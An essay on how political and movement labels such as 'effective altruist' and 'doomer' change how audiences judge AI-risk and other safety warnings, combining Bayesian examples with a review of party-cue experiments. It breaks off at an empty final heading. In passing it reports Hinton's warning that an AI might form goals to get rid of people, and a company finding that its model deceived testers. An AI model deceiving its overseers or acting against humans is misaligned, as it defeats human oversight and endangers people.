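# How Political and Movement Labels Affect the Credibility of Safety Warnings

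## What a factional label is and how it attaches to a warning

People who warn of a large danger usually belong to a group, such as a party, church, company, profession or movement. Their opponents can then respond to that membership instead of the warning. Climate scientists, critics of risky virus research and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have all met this response. Political scientists and psychologists have tried to measure how much it changes what audiences believe.

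### One claim, four speakers

By late 2026, very different people had made some version of the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A listener could reasonably draw different conclusions from each of them.

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that even without a malicious user, an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". He puts the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton replied that he was conveying a serious risk rather than making a prediction, and that nobody would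 get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. A listener can therefore infer that an expert on the technology thinks the danger is real, but not that anyone has measured the 10%. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's risks, which removes one reason to suspect him of speaking for an employer.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) lists his warnings, from AI-assisted bioweapons to a superintelligent system that wipes out humanity, and calls them "astonishing admissions". His position can make these warnings more or less credible. He sees systems that outsiders do not, and a warning that might frighten his own investors looks like a statement against his interest. But talk of world-ending power also advertises the product, and strict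 rules can hurt smaller rivals more than a rich company.

Pope Leo XIV told reporters on a flight in September 2026 that the concerns of AI specialists "should be taken seriously" and were not "fake news", according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026). He was openly relying on the specialists, so his words add almost no evidence about AI itself. They do show that a man who does not build or sell AI finds the specialists worth hearing. His warning was also mild. He said on the same flight that the prospect of AI destroying humanity does not keep him up at night, as The Tablet reported in *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026).

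The fourth speaker is an effective altruist. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has funded much of the work on AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Many members later went to work on AI because they believed it had a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. When a member repeats this warning, listeners can infer that the member has probably thought about the question longer than most people. They can also suspect that the member learned the view from other members, in which case ten members who agree have not made ten independent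 judgements. But listeners can't safely assume that every member holds this view. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes as a member that many others, including some who work in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone.

### Label, credibility, discount

The four speakers make nearly the same claim, but their credibility varies. *Credibility* is how far an audience believes a source, and it depends on how expert and honest the audience thinks the source is. A *source discount* is the reduction in belief in a warning because of who gives it. Suppose a reader sees the claim about AI unsigned and thinks it 20% likely to be true, then lowers that estimate to 12% after learning that an effective altruist wrote it. The source discount is eight percentage points, whether or not the reader was right to lower the estimate.

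A *factional label* is a name that ties a warning, or the person giving it, to a party, movement or ideology, whether or not the tie is real. Sources disagree, for example, about Amodei's connection to effective altruism (EA). eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes him as a key figure in EA's early days who now distances himself from it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither he nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, once sympathetic to EA and now one of its fiercest critics, counts him among the very first effective altruists and, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), calls the whole company "basically an EA organization".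 Few listeners will work out which account is correct, and the label can lower their trust in Amodei either way.

### What a label is aimed at

An opponent can apply a label to the factual warning, the person giving it, or the *intervention*, meaning the rule, pause, test or other measure proposed in response. A warning can be true even if the person giving it is a fraud or the law it inspires is foolish.

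Critics of the AI safety community differ widely in their views, and criticizing effective altruism does not imply being relaxed about AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine a country that neglects its aviation engineers and instead pays new graduates and hobby bloggers vast sums to think about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire ridicules both the AI safety community and its extinction scenario, but it does not attack regulation, and Greenwood offers the slow, boring process that produced American drone rules as the model to follow. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants AI restrained but argues that effective altruists are the wrong people to do it, because they have grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future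 to AI.

Listeners also let their view of one target affect their view of another. In *solution aversion*, they doubt that the problem described in a warning exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. This can happen without any label, but a label that brings an unwelcome remedy to mind may well trigger it.

### How a label attaches

The AI case is recent enough to trace from the start. The steps below overlap, and the process can stall at any of them.

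A label begins to attach to a warning through the few people who first give it. Before a danger is widely recognised, the people who work on it tend to have a high tolerance for odd ideas. Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists (an online community devoted to better reasoning) for nearly twenty years, recalls in *EA Safety* (2026) that they grew from a single personal blog around 2006–07 into a set of powerful institutions. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist whom eNCA interviewed at an EA conference, first found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting", but now thinks that without those pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously. He may be right, but the pioneers also affect how the warning is received, because newcomers to the topic meet it together with the people who first gave it.

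A label can also attach through ties of money, work and friendship. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who works at Anthropic. These ties are not sinister in themselves, since a small field has few funders and people who meet through it can end up married. But a critic who points to them is describing real connections.

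With a collective name, a speaker can refer to everyone in the diagram as "they". Rao calls the rationalist community "the EA formation". In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL, which Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Longtermists hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.) David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Donald Trump, prefers "Doomer Industrial Complex". Such names may describe real overlaps, but they also let a speaker attribute to every member what only some believe.

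Once the name exists, opponents can link it to traits that a given audience already dislikes. In EA's case, they can point to Sam Bankman-Fried, once its best-known supporter, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. Some members have also argued for open borders. Opponents can emphasize the politics to conservatives and the share of white men to progressives. None of this bears on whether an AI system could escape human control.

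In the last step, critics use the label instead of replying to the warning. In September 2026, the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", which makes no claim about AI that anyone could check. Forlini reads such attacks as an attempt to discredit a much broader public anxiety before it leads to legislation. If so, the label has spread to people who have never met an effective altruist.

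Ties to a faction alone do not guarantee that its label will attach to a warning. In May 2026, Pope Leo presented his first encyclical, a formal papal letter, which dealt with AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) pictured him at the event greeting Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. A determined critic could link the Vatican to EA through Olah. Persuading listeners to apply the EA label to the pope would be hard, probably because they already have a label for him and a better explanation of his interest in AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Pope*, reports that he chose the name Leo partly because Leo XIII had confronted the Industrial Revolution.

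### They profit, they are cranks, they are not us

The same label can convey quite different accusations.

One charge is that the person giving the warning has a bad motive. When Elon Musk backed a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, some in Silicon Valley suggested that he wanted time for his own laboratory to catch up, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). Torres argues that Anthropic's sale of shares will send billions of dollars to EA. Such a charge can make the person seem less honest, and evidence about who holds shares and who pays whom can help test it.

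The charge of poor judgement is an attack on perceived expertise. Examples include Greenwood's "enormous weirdos" and the *New York Post*'s "wacky cult". The accused may be sincere, but their critics say they have talked one another into something silly. The natural answer is a record of sound predictions or the agreement of experts outside the group.

The charge of foreign identity is harder to answer because it need not allege dishonesty or ignorance. A White House memo accused EA of preferring to save "shrimp over families", mocking its concern for animals. An X account linked to the Pentagon announced that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The implication is that people like us do not believe this. When the charge works, it does so through *identity-protective reasoning*, in which people judge evidence so as to stay in line with their own group. The speaker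 cannot counter it by disclosing funding or making a better argument. Hinton seems to have recognized this danger. When Anthropic brought in philosophers to discuss whether AI deserves moral concern, he remarked that anyone who talks about duties to these "aliens" will lose the audience, and that he was content to be selfish and side with humans.

In practice, critics mix these charges. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* describes a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen condemned those who fear the pace of AI for a "nihilistic wish, so trendy among our elites", for fewer people and more suffering. He was accusing them of both a vile motive and membership of a disliked class. His accusation covers people who work on "tech ethics" and "risk management" as well as those who fear extinction.

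### Who does the labelling

Opponents of regulation such as Andreessen and Sacks are the obvious users of labels, but rivals within the same field may be more inventive at making them up. Two critics of the AI industry coined "TESCREAL." Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described that year's public warnings as cover for battles between people who feared far-future risks, people alarmed by existing chatbots and deepfakes, and people motivated by profit or national security. These rivalries gave each camp a reason to label the others.

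Journalists use factional labels because readers need help following the debate. ITPro Today's guide, syndicated from the *Washington Post*, described "subcultures" and a "sect" that is certain AI could kill everyone. Three years later, McQue (2026) wrote in *The AI safety debate is confusing* that the debate is not a clash between two sides, but still had to sort the participants into factions to explain it.

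Members of a movement also use labels. People in EA chose that name and apply it to themselves, and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander once labelled Rao's blog "postrationalist" on a map he drew of the surrounding community. Members also disagree about what the name EA covers. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has long received much more of the movement's money. Olvera points to an estimate that EA-style giving has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children, and complains that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority.

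### Other names that recur

*AI safety* is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The phrase once referred to practical problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. It now often refers to alignment, the problem of keeping a system on its makers' side even if it becomes smarter than they are. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity," in that everyone claims to support it but means something different by it.

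A *doomer* is someone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the name is mostly hostile. Kennedy calls Amodei "Doomer Dario". Reporters also use the word as shorthand, as Kaste does in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a radio report on people such as Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word implies a gloomy temperament as well as a belief, and people apply it both to someone who sees a 10% risk and wants safety tests and to someone who expects extinction and wants all work to stop. Kaste also notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement acknowledging a "risk of extinction from AI", so the word could cover much of the industry.

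Biology has its own contested terms. *Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Supporters say this work helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an accident could start one. The *lab-leak hypothesis* is the claim that the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, rather than passing to people from animals with no laboratory involved. People can accept or reject this claim about a past event whatever they think of gain-of-function research, but in American politics the two soon became linked.

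## When it is reasonable to discount a warning because of its source

How much a warning from an effective altruist, an oil company or a virologist should change a listener's view of the danger depends on how readily that source would have given the warning if there were no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, expresses this relationship mathematically.

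### How far a warning should move a listener

Take a listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. This starting belief is the *prior*, and in odds it is 1 to 9. When a source gives a warning, the listener should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the source is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should stay at 10%. For example, a smoke alarm that rings all day gives no information about whether there is a fire, however loud it is.

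A careful source might warn 80% of the time when danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. An alarmist source warns almost every time, whether or not the danger is real. A reluctant source, such as a company with a dangerous product, has an interest in staying quiet, so it seldom warns, and it almost never warns without cause.

| Source | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
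|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Alarmist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.5% | 4% |
| Reluctant | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 53% | 6% |

The reluctant source misses most real dangers, so its silence is the least reassuring of the three, but its warning is the strongest evidence of danger. The alarmist's warning is nearly worthless, but if the alarmist says there is nothing to worry about, which is rare, the listener has good reason to worry much less.

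Suppose also that a precaution costs 15 and would avert a loss of 100, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 15%. A listener who considers the source careful puts the chance at 31% after hearing the warning, and should act. If somebody then persuades the listener to label the source an alarmist, the listener's estimate falls to 12.5% and the precaution no longer looks worth its cost, even though nobody has said anything new about the danger.

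That reversal is reasonable only if the label accurately describes how the source behaves. In this example, wrongly dismissing a careful source is the worse mistake, because the listener saves 15 but accepts an expected loss of 31, a net loss of 16. A listener who wrongly heeds an alarmist spends 15 to avert an expected loss of 12.5, and so loses only 2.5. If the listener can't tell which sort of source it is and gives each an even chance, the warning should raise belief to about 17%, which still justifies a precaution that costs 15, though not one that costs 25. So merely suspecting that the speaker is an alarmist may not be enough reason to ignore the warning.

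Even a deserved discount does not by itself justify becoming less worried on hearing a warning. The alarmist's warning leaves the listener at 12.5%, slightly more worried than before. Becoming less worried would require a further reason, and plain dislike of the speaker is not one. One possible reason is that a hostile source can be expected to use its best material, so a weak attack suggests there is nothing worse to find. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes rational decision making in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's good opinion of that candidate.

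The best guide to how much to discount a source's warnings is its record, including how many of its earlier warnings were false and whether it has ever looked into a danger and announced that there was little to fear. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record is thin, and people fall back on the label, which can badly mislead them. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants turned to the politically like-minded for help with nonpolitical tasks even when other people were more accurate, thus applying a political discount where politics was irrelevant.

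### When several people give the same warning

A second careful source now gives the same warning. If the two sources reached their judgements independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 4 for each one, which gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% probability. But if the second source belongs to the same circle and only repeats the first one's evidence, it would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener should stay at 31%, however many times the same evidence is repeated.

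Most real circles fall between complete copying and complete independence. If the second speaker copies the first speaker half the time and otherwise judges independently, the two warnings together justify 40% confidence that the warning is correct.

Critics rely on this argument when they point to the small number of funders behind AI safety work, and so does anyone who worries that ten effective altruists have learned their view from one another. Some people close to the field share the worry. The forum post *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* is about how these biases affect expert communities, especially the AI risk community.

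The argument has limits, because people who share evidence may still have checked it. If ten competent people have each gone through the same calculation, a listener has good reason to think that it contains no slip, although they can't rule out a mistake in the data they all used. The same reasoning applies to sceptics. If fifty commentators call a warning hysterical because they all read the same column, a listener has heard only one independent judgement.

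### The value of a biased adviser

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, even if the biased advice is no cheaper and has no special value of its own. In particular, it can be rational to consult someone who shares one's leaning.

The sources above show why. If the price of the precaution rises from 15 to 40, the listener needs to be more than 40% sure before acting. The careful source is then useless to this listener, who will do nothing whether it stays silent or gives a warning, because the warning raises belief only to 31%. The reluctant source can still change the decision, because its warning raises belief to 53%. An official inclined to do nothing should therefore want to hear from an adviser with the same inclination, whose warning would be strong enough to change the plan. Myers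 (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this reasoning to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal could do in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a version in which the adviser speaks strategically. A policymaker values a project at a known amount plus an unknown amount that only the adviser can see. The adviser has a leaning, which plays the same role as the policymaker's known amount, and can say "good" or "bad". Suppose the policymaker's known amount is 0.2 and the unknown amount is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1. An adviser who shares the leaning of 0.2 objects only when the unknown amount is below −0.2, which is exactly when the project would leave the policymaker worse off. An adviser with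 a leaning of −0.7 objects unless the unknown amount is above 0.7. From that objection, the policymaker can infer only that the unknown amount averages −0.15. The project still looks worth 0.05, so it goes ahead. Many warnings from committed opponents of a technology, including some correct ones, probably fail to change decisions for the same reason.

Letterie and Swank then added a parliament that has to approve the project. A policymaker who wants to learn the truth should pick an adviser with the same leaning, but one who needs to convince a sufficiently opposed parliament does better with an adviser whose leaning is closer to the median member's. The person whose warning is most useful to an official may therefore be the wrong person to persuade others.

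People who listen only to their own side can miss real dangers. In the example, the reluctant source stays silent 92% of the time and misses six out of ten real dangers, so a listener who consults nobody else will nearly always get the message that doing nothing is fine. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) showed that a preference for like-minded advisers can polarise opinion, and that the bias can become permanent if information is hard to obtain. An adviser's knowledge matters as well as their political leaning. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader with two advisers. One is politically aligned but knows less or may repeat what is already known, and the other is better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful.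 The leader replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further.

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that American voters reasoned roughly this way about newspapers' presidential endorsements. An endorsement of the Democrat had less influence coming from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one, and the same held in reverse for Republicans. In the 2000 campaign, the *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* endorsement of George W. Bush each won over an estimated less than 1% of the paper's readers, while the largest effects came from surprising endorsements in Chicago and Denver (Brown University, 2011). These voters seem to have discounted predictable advice without ignoring advice altogether, though choosing a candidate is not the same as judging whether a danger is real.

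### What gives a listener grounds for trust

Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) when a voter can learn from a speaker who is free to lie. In their model, the voter has to choose between two options, the speaker says that one is better or worse than the other, and the voter is unsure what the speaker knows and wants. As Lupia (2004) summarised it, the speaker can then persuade the voter only if the voter thinks that the speaker has knowledge and that the two of them have interests in common. These conditions are close to the two parts of credibility, expertise and honesty, but common interest differs slightly from honesty. Even an honest speaker who wants something quite different from the listener may give advice that suits only the speaker.

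The conditions depend on what the listener perceives, so someone who only appears to have both qualities will be believed. A speaker who does have them won't be believed if the listener doesn't see them, and a factional label can hide either one.

Fortunately, strangers can also persuade one another when outside forces make lying unattractive. Lupia lists three:

- *Verification.* Someone may check the claim, so a false warning is likely to come to light.
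- *Penalties for lying.* A witness under oath has more to lose than a guest on a podcast.
- *Observable costly effort.* The speaker visibly gives something up in order to speak, which few people would do for a warning they didn't believe.

In the earlier example, all three make a false warning less likely. An alarmist who would lose a licence for an unfounded alarm might warn in safe conditions 10% of the time instead of 70%, and would then deserve more belief than the careful source, whether or not the listener likes the alarmist any better. Hinton's departure from Google is a reasonable example of costly effort. It is good evidence that he means what he says, though he could still be mistaken about the technology.

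### Ad hominem arguments and the genetic fallacy

Logicians have names for the bad versions of these arguments. Someone commits the *circumstantial ad hominem* by rejecting a claim because of the speaker's situation, such as a job, an investment or membership of a movement, as in "He sells AI, so his talk of danger is false." Someone commits the *genetic fallacy* by rejecting a claim because of how it began or how people came to believe it, as in "The fear of AI started among bloggers, so there is nothing in it." Ideas with odd beginnings can be right. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves, though the daydream itself was no evidence for it.

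Bayes' rule shows the error in both arguments. If a critic proves that a source is completely unreliable, with a likelihood ratio of 1, the listener should ignore the warning and go back to the earlier estimate of 10%. Going to zero is a fallacy, because showing that someone had no good reason to say something removes a reason for believing it but does not show that it is false.

A speaker's motives can be a good reason to doubt a claim when the audience has to take the speaker's word for it. If a laboratory director says that her safety records are excellent but confidential, her listeners should care that her funding depends on a good safety record. Once she publishes the records and an inspector with no stake in the laboratory checks them, her motive has no bearing on what they contain. The same applies when an AI company reports that its model deceived its testers. The company may well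 want publicity, but if it releases the test and outsiders get the same result, critics need to find a fault in the test.

Few warnings rest entirely on the speaker's word or entirely on evidence that others can check. A director who publishes her safety record might include only the good years, so her motive is still relevant to what she left out. Most listeners also can't interpret a safety record or test an AI model themselves. They rely on other people's word that someone has checked, and then the checkers' motives matter, especially if they come from the same circle as the person giving the warning. Forecasts are the hardest case because they depend on judgement. Even an expert who inspects every argument behind Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction must decide how far to trust the way he weighed them. A critic can fairly ask about his motives, provided the critic also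 asks about the motives of people who put the chance close to zero.

### Two explanations of partisan disbelief

The discussion so far is about how a listener should reason. When one party's supporters accept a warning and another's reject it, those who reject it may be reasonably discounting its source, or they may be protecting their side.

In "Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm," Kahan argues that people divide on issues such as climate change and nuclear power because of identity-protective reasoning. In Bayesian terms, the position that prevails in a person's group determines the likelihood ratio, which is the weight the person gives to new evidence. Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which the person's existing belief determines the ratio. The two are easy to confuse because group loyalty usually shaped the existing belief as well. It should be possible to tell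 them apart on a new issue, where people have no real prior beliefs, because identity-protective reasoning predicts that partisans will disagree about the evidence even there.

The rival explanation is that people update their beliefs in the ordinary way but trust different sources. Hardly anyone can check a climate model, so nearly everyone relies on someone else's word. If a liberal regards climate scientists as careful and a conservative regards them as alarmist, the same warning might leave the liberal 31% confident that it is true and the conservative 12.5%, even though both are trying to get the answer right. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, found that Bayesians who disagree about how biased a public source is can stay divided, or move further apart, after receiving the same information.

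Distrust and motive can produce identical numbers. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) models a motivated reasoner as someone who follows Bayes' rule but acts as if there were one extra piece of evidence, which favours the more attractive conclusion. Suppose the conservative does consider climate scientists careful, which means a ratio of 4, but finds their conclusion so unwelcome that the extra "evidence" cuts the odds to about a third of what they would otherwise be. The result is again 12.5%, so a survey that recorded only this final belief could not show whether the cause was distrust or motive.

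In a 2019 review of research on climate opinion, James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that most of the studies cited as proof of motivated reasoning fit equally well with another explanation, that citizens want accurate beliefs but differ over what counts as credible evidence. Experiments in which people like a policy better after hearing that their party supports it are ambiguous in the same way, since trusting one's own party's judgement is not in itself a bias.

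A good record or a more trusted speaker ought to help when people discount a warning because they distrust its source. But if they object to the conclusion itself, a trusted speaker may lose their trust by stating it.

Kahan accepts part of the criticism and calls many studies in the field invalid. People who keep their opinion after reading contrary evidence may have started with a strong prior, or may have seen the evidence before. Researchers also can't rely on comparing two sides that received different evidence, because one side's evidence may have been better. He prefers to show everyone the same item and change only its political meaning. In one such study, people watched a film of a political protest and split over whether the protesters had resorted to violence. This design doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who already believes that the other side's protesters are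 rougher will see an ambiguous shove differently, even without wanting to.

Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a clean test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that nobody had yet managed this for partisanship. A financial motive is easier to manipulate. In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) let some of their 4,000 American participants take $20 that would otherwise have gone to fighting climate change, and about four in ten of them took it. The participants offered the money had an incentive to persuade themselves that the science was shaky. They guessed that 33 out of 100 climate scientists doubted humans were the main cause of warming, while a control group without the offer guessed 36. The difference was not statistically significant, and self-serving denial would predict a higher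 guess from the group offered the money. This is evidence against self-serving denial, at least over $20, but the experiment did not test party loyalty.

Thaler designed an experiment to separate the effect of motive from that of prior beliefs. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime and refugees, and had them give a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They were then told either that the true answer was higher or that it was lower, and had to judge whether this message came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they had just called both directions equally likely, they could learn nothing about the source from the message. They nonetheless rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. The effect appeared on eight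 of nine political topics, and Thaler found it again when he repeated the experiment a year later. This is strong evidence that motive plays some part. But the sources had no name, record or affiliation, so the experiment can't show how much of the discount on a labelled source comes from motive.

*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies in which 4,010 participants judged the quality of politically relevant research. Some judged it before learning the result, and their judgments served as a benchmark for people who knew the result from the start. In the latter group, what people already believed and what they wanted to be true each independently biased their judgments. Stronger analytic thinking does not seem to increase the bias, although some researchers had feared it would. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to an unbiased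 Bayesian's answer on political questions.

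## Experiments on sources tied to a party or movement

Thaler's participants judged messages from sources that had no name, record or party. Other researchers identify who is behind a message. They keep the message the same, randomly vary who appears to back it, and compare how much people believe or support it. Most of them study policies and political opinions, so applying their results to warnings of danger requires some care.

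### One welfare plan, two parties

A *party cue* is a signal that a party or its leaders support or oppose a claim or policy. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen tested how strong such a cue can be. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with firm views on welfare and showed them a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, food stamps, housing, day care and college tuition. Others read about a plan harsher than any in the country, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. According to the report, either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

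Students preferred plans backed by their own party. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated a plan 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave a Republican plan 5.49 and a Democratic one 2.69. The plan's content had no detectable effect of its own on either group, and liberals rated the harsh Democratic plan (5.70) much higher than the generous Republican one (3.75). Liberals could tell the plans apart, since in a second study those who saw no party cue preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as closely as the others did.

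In Cohen's last study, 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme, and some of them also learned that Democrats opposed it. Of the students who weren't told this, 76% wrote an editorial in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who were told wrote one against it. Both groups remembered equally many details, so laziness does not explain the difference. Students who knew of the Democrats' opposition were more likely to imagine that the programme led to menial work at the minimum wage, while the others were more likely to imagine good jobs at good wages. A factional label on a safety warning could likewise change what people take the warning to mean. For example, a reader who thinks a proposal for testing AI systems comes from zealots may imagine that it calls for a ban.

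The students did not notice the labels' influence. In the first study, they rated the details of the plan as a strong influence on their opinion (5.71 out of 7) and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican as a weak one (3.25). Asking people whether a label sways them is therefore a poor way to measure its effect.

Cohen's samples were small, and the students were committed partisans judging an unfamiliar plan, so party cues were likely to influence them. In larger experiments, the content of a policy mattered more. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes work by Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that people with clear information about a policy were less likely to let party cues dictate their opinion. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference, which is consistent with Cohen's study, where students paid attention but still followed their party.

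### Judging the expert by the conclusion

In 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman reversed the question and asked whether people decide who is an expert based on the position that person takes. They showed 1,500 Americans the photograph and credentials of a fictional scientist who had a doctorate, a post at an elite university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants also read one of two excerpts from his book, assigned at random, which described climate change either as an established danger or as a matter on which the evidence was still unsettled.

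The researchers sorted participants by values instead of party and kept the scientist's credentials the same throughout. When he called climate change an established danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to consider him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so.

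Kahan explains such results by identity-protective reasoning. People's differing prior beliefs could also explain the split, as with the film of the protest. Either way, credentials may do little to persuade a hostile audience, because people may dislike the warning first and then conclude that the person giving it is not much of an expert.

### The president's voice and the actor's

*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) separates the effect of a president's argument from the effect of the president making it. Barack Obama and Donald Trump had each given a televised address with both welcoming and restrictive passages on immigration, so the researchers could cut a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant clip from each. Some participants heard a clip in the president's own voice. Others heard an actor read the same words, with an introduction that didn't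 name the president. A third group heard one of the presidents pardon a Thanksgiving turkey, to test whether his voice alone changed opinions about immigration (it didn't), and a control group heard nothing. The experiment included 7,125 Democrats and 5,974 Republicans and ran in October and November 2020.

Most of the effect came from the words rather than the speaker. In seven of the eight combinations of clip and party, hearing an actor read the words shifted answers to 16 questions about immigration toward the clip's position by 2% to 5%. A president's own voice added to this only when he told his own supporters something they did not expect. Trump's welcoming clip moved Republicans by 6.9%, and his voice accounted for 60% of that. Obama's restrictive clip moved Democrats by 7.6%, and his voice accounted for 44% of that. In Cohen's first study, too, people on both sides rated a Republican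 plan higher when it was generous (4.94) than when it was harsh (3.70). Knight and Chiang found the same pattern in newspaper endorsements.

More surprising is what did not happen. Republicans gave no detectable discount to a clip because they heard Obama speak it, and Democrats gave none to Trump's. The researchers' model offers a reason. It implies that

change in belief on learning the source = (1 − *p*) × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)

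where *p* is the probability that the listener already gave to this source, *b*₁ is how far the listener believes the claim when it comes from this source, and *b*₀ is how far the listener believes it when it comes from anyone else. If listeners have already guessed the speaker, *p* is close to 1 and his name tells them very little. The guesses bear this out. People who heard the actor were most often wrong about which president had given the speech when the clip ran against that president's reputation.

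An experiment that only compares signed and unsigned versions of a claim can underestimate how much readers discount its source, because readers may already suspect who wrote the unsigned version. Suppose a reader would give a claim about AI a 20% chance of being true if an effective altruist wrote it and 40% if anyone else did. If the claim is unsigned and the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an effective altruist wrote it, the reader will give it a 38% chance of being true. Learning that an effective altruist did write it lowers that by 18 points. A second reader who distrusts effective altruists just as much, but thinks there is an 80% chance that one wrote the claim, will give the unsigned version a 24% chance of being true, and learning that one did lowers that by only 4 points.

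The participants answered straight after listening, so the experiment did not test whether the effects lasted. It also used only one leader from each party, and the clips were emotional appeals with few facts to verify. A listener who must take a speaker's word for a technical claim may care more about who is speaking.

### A chatbot with the wrong politics

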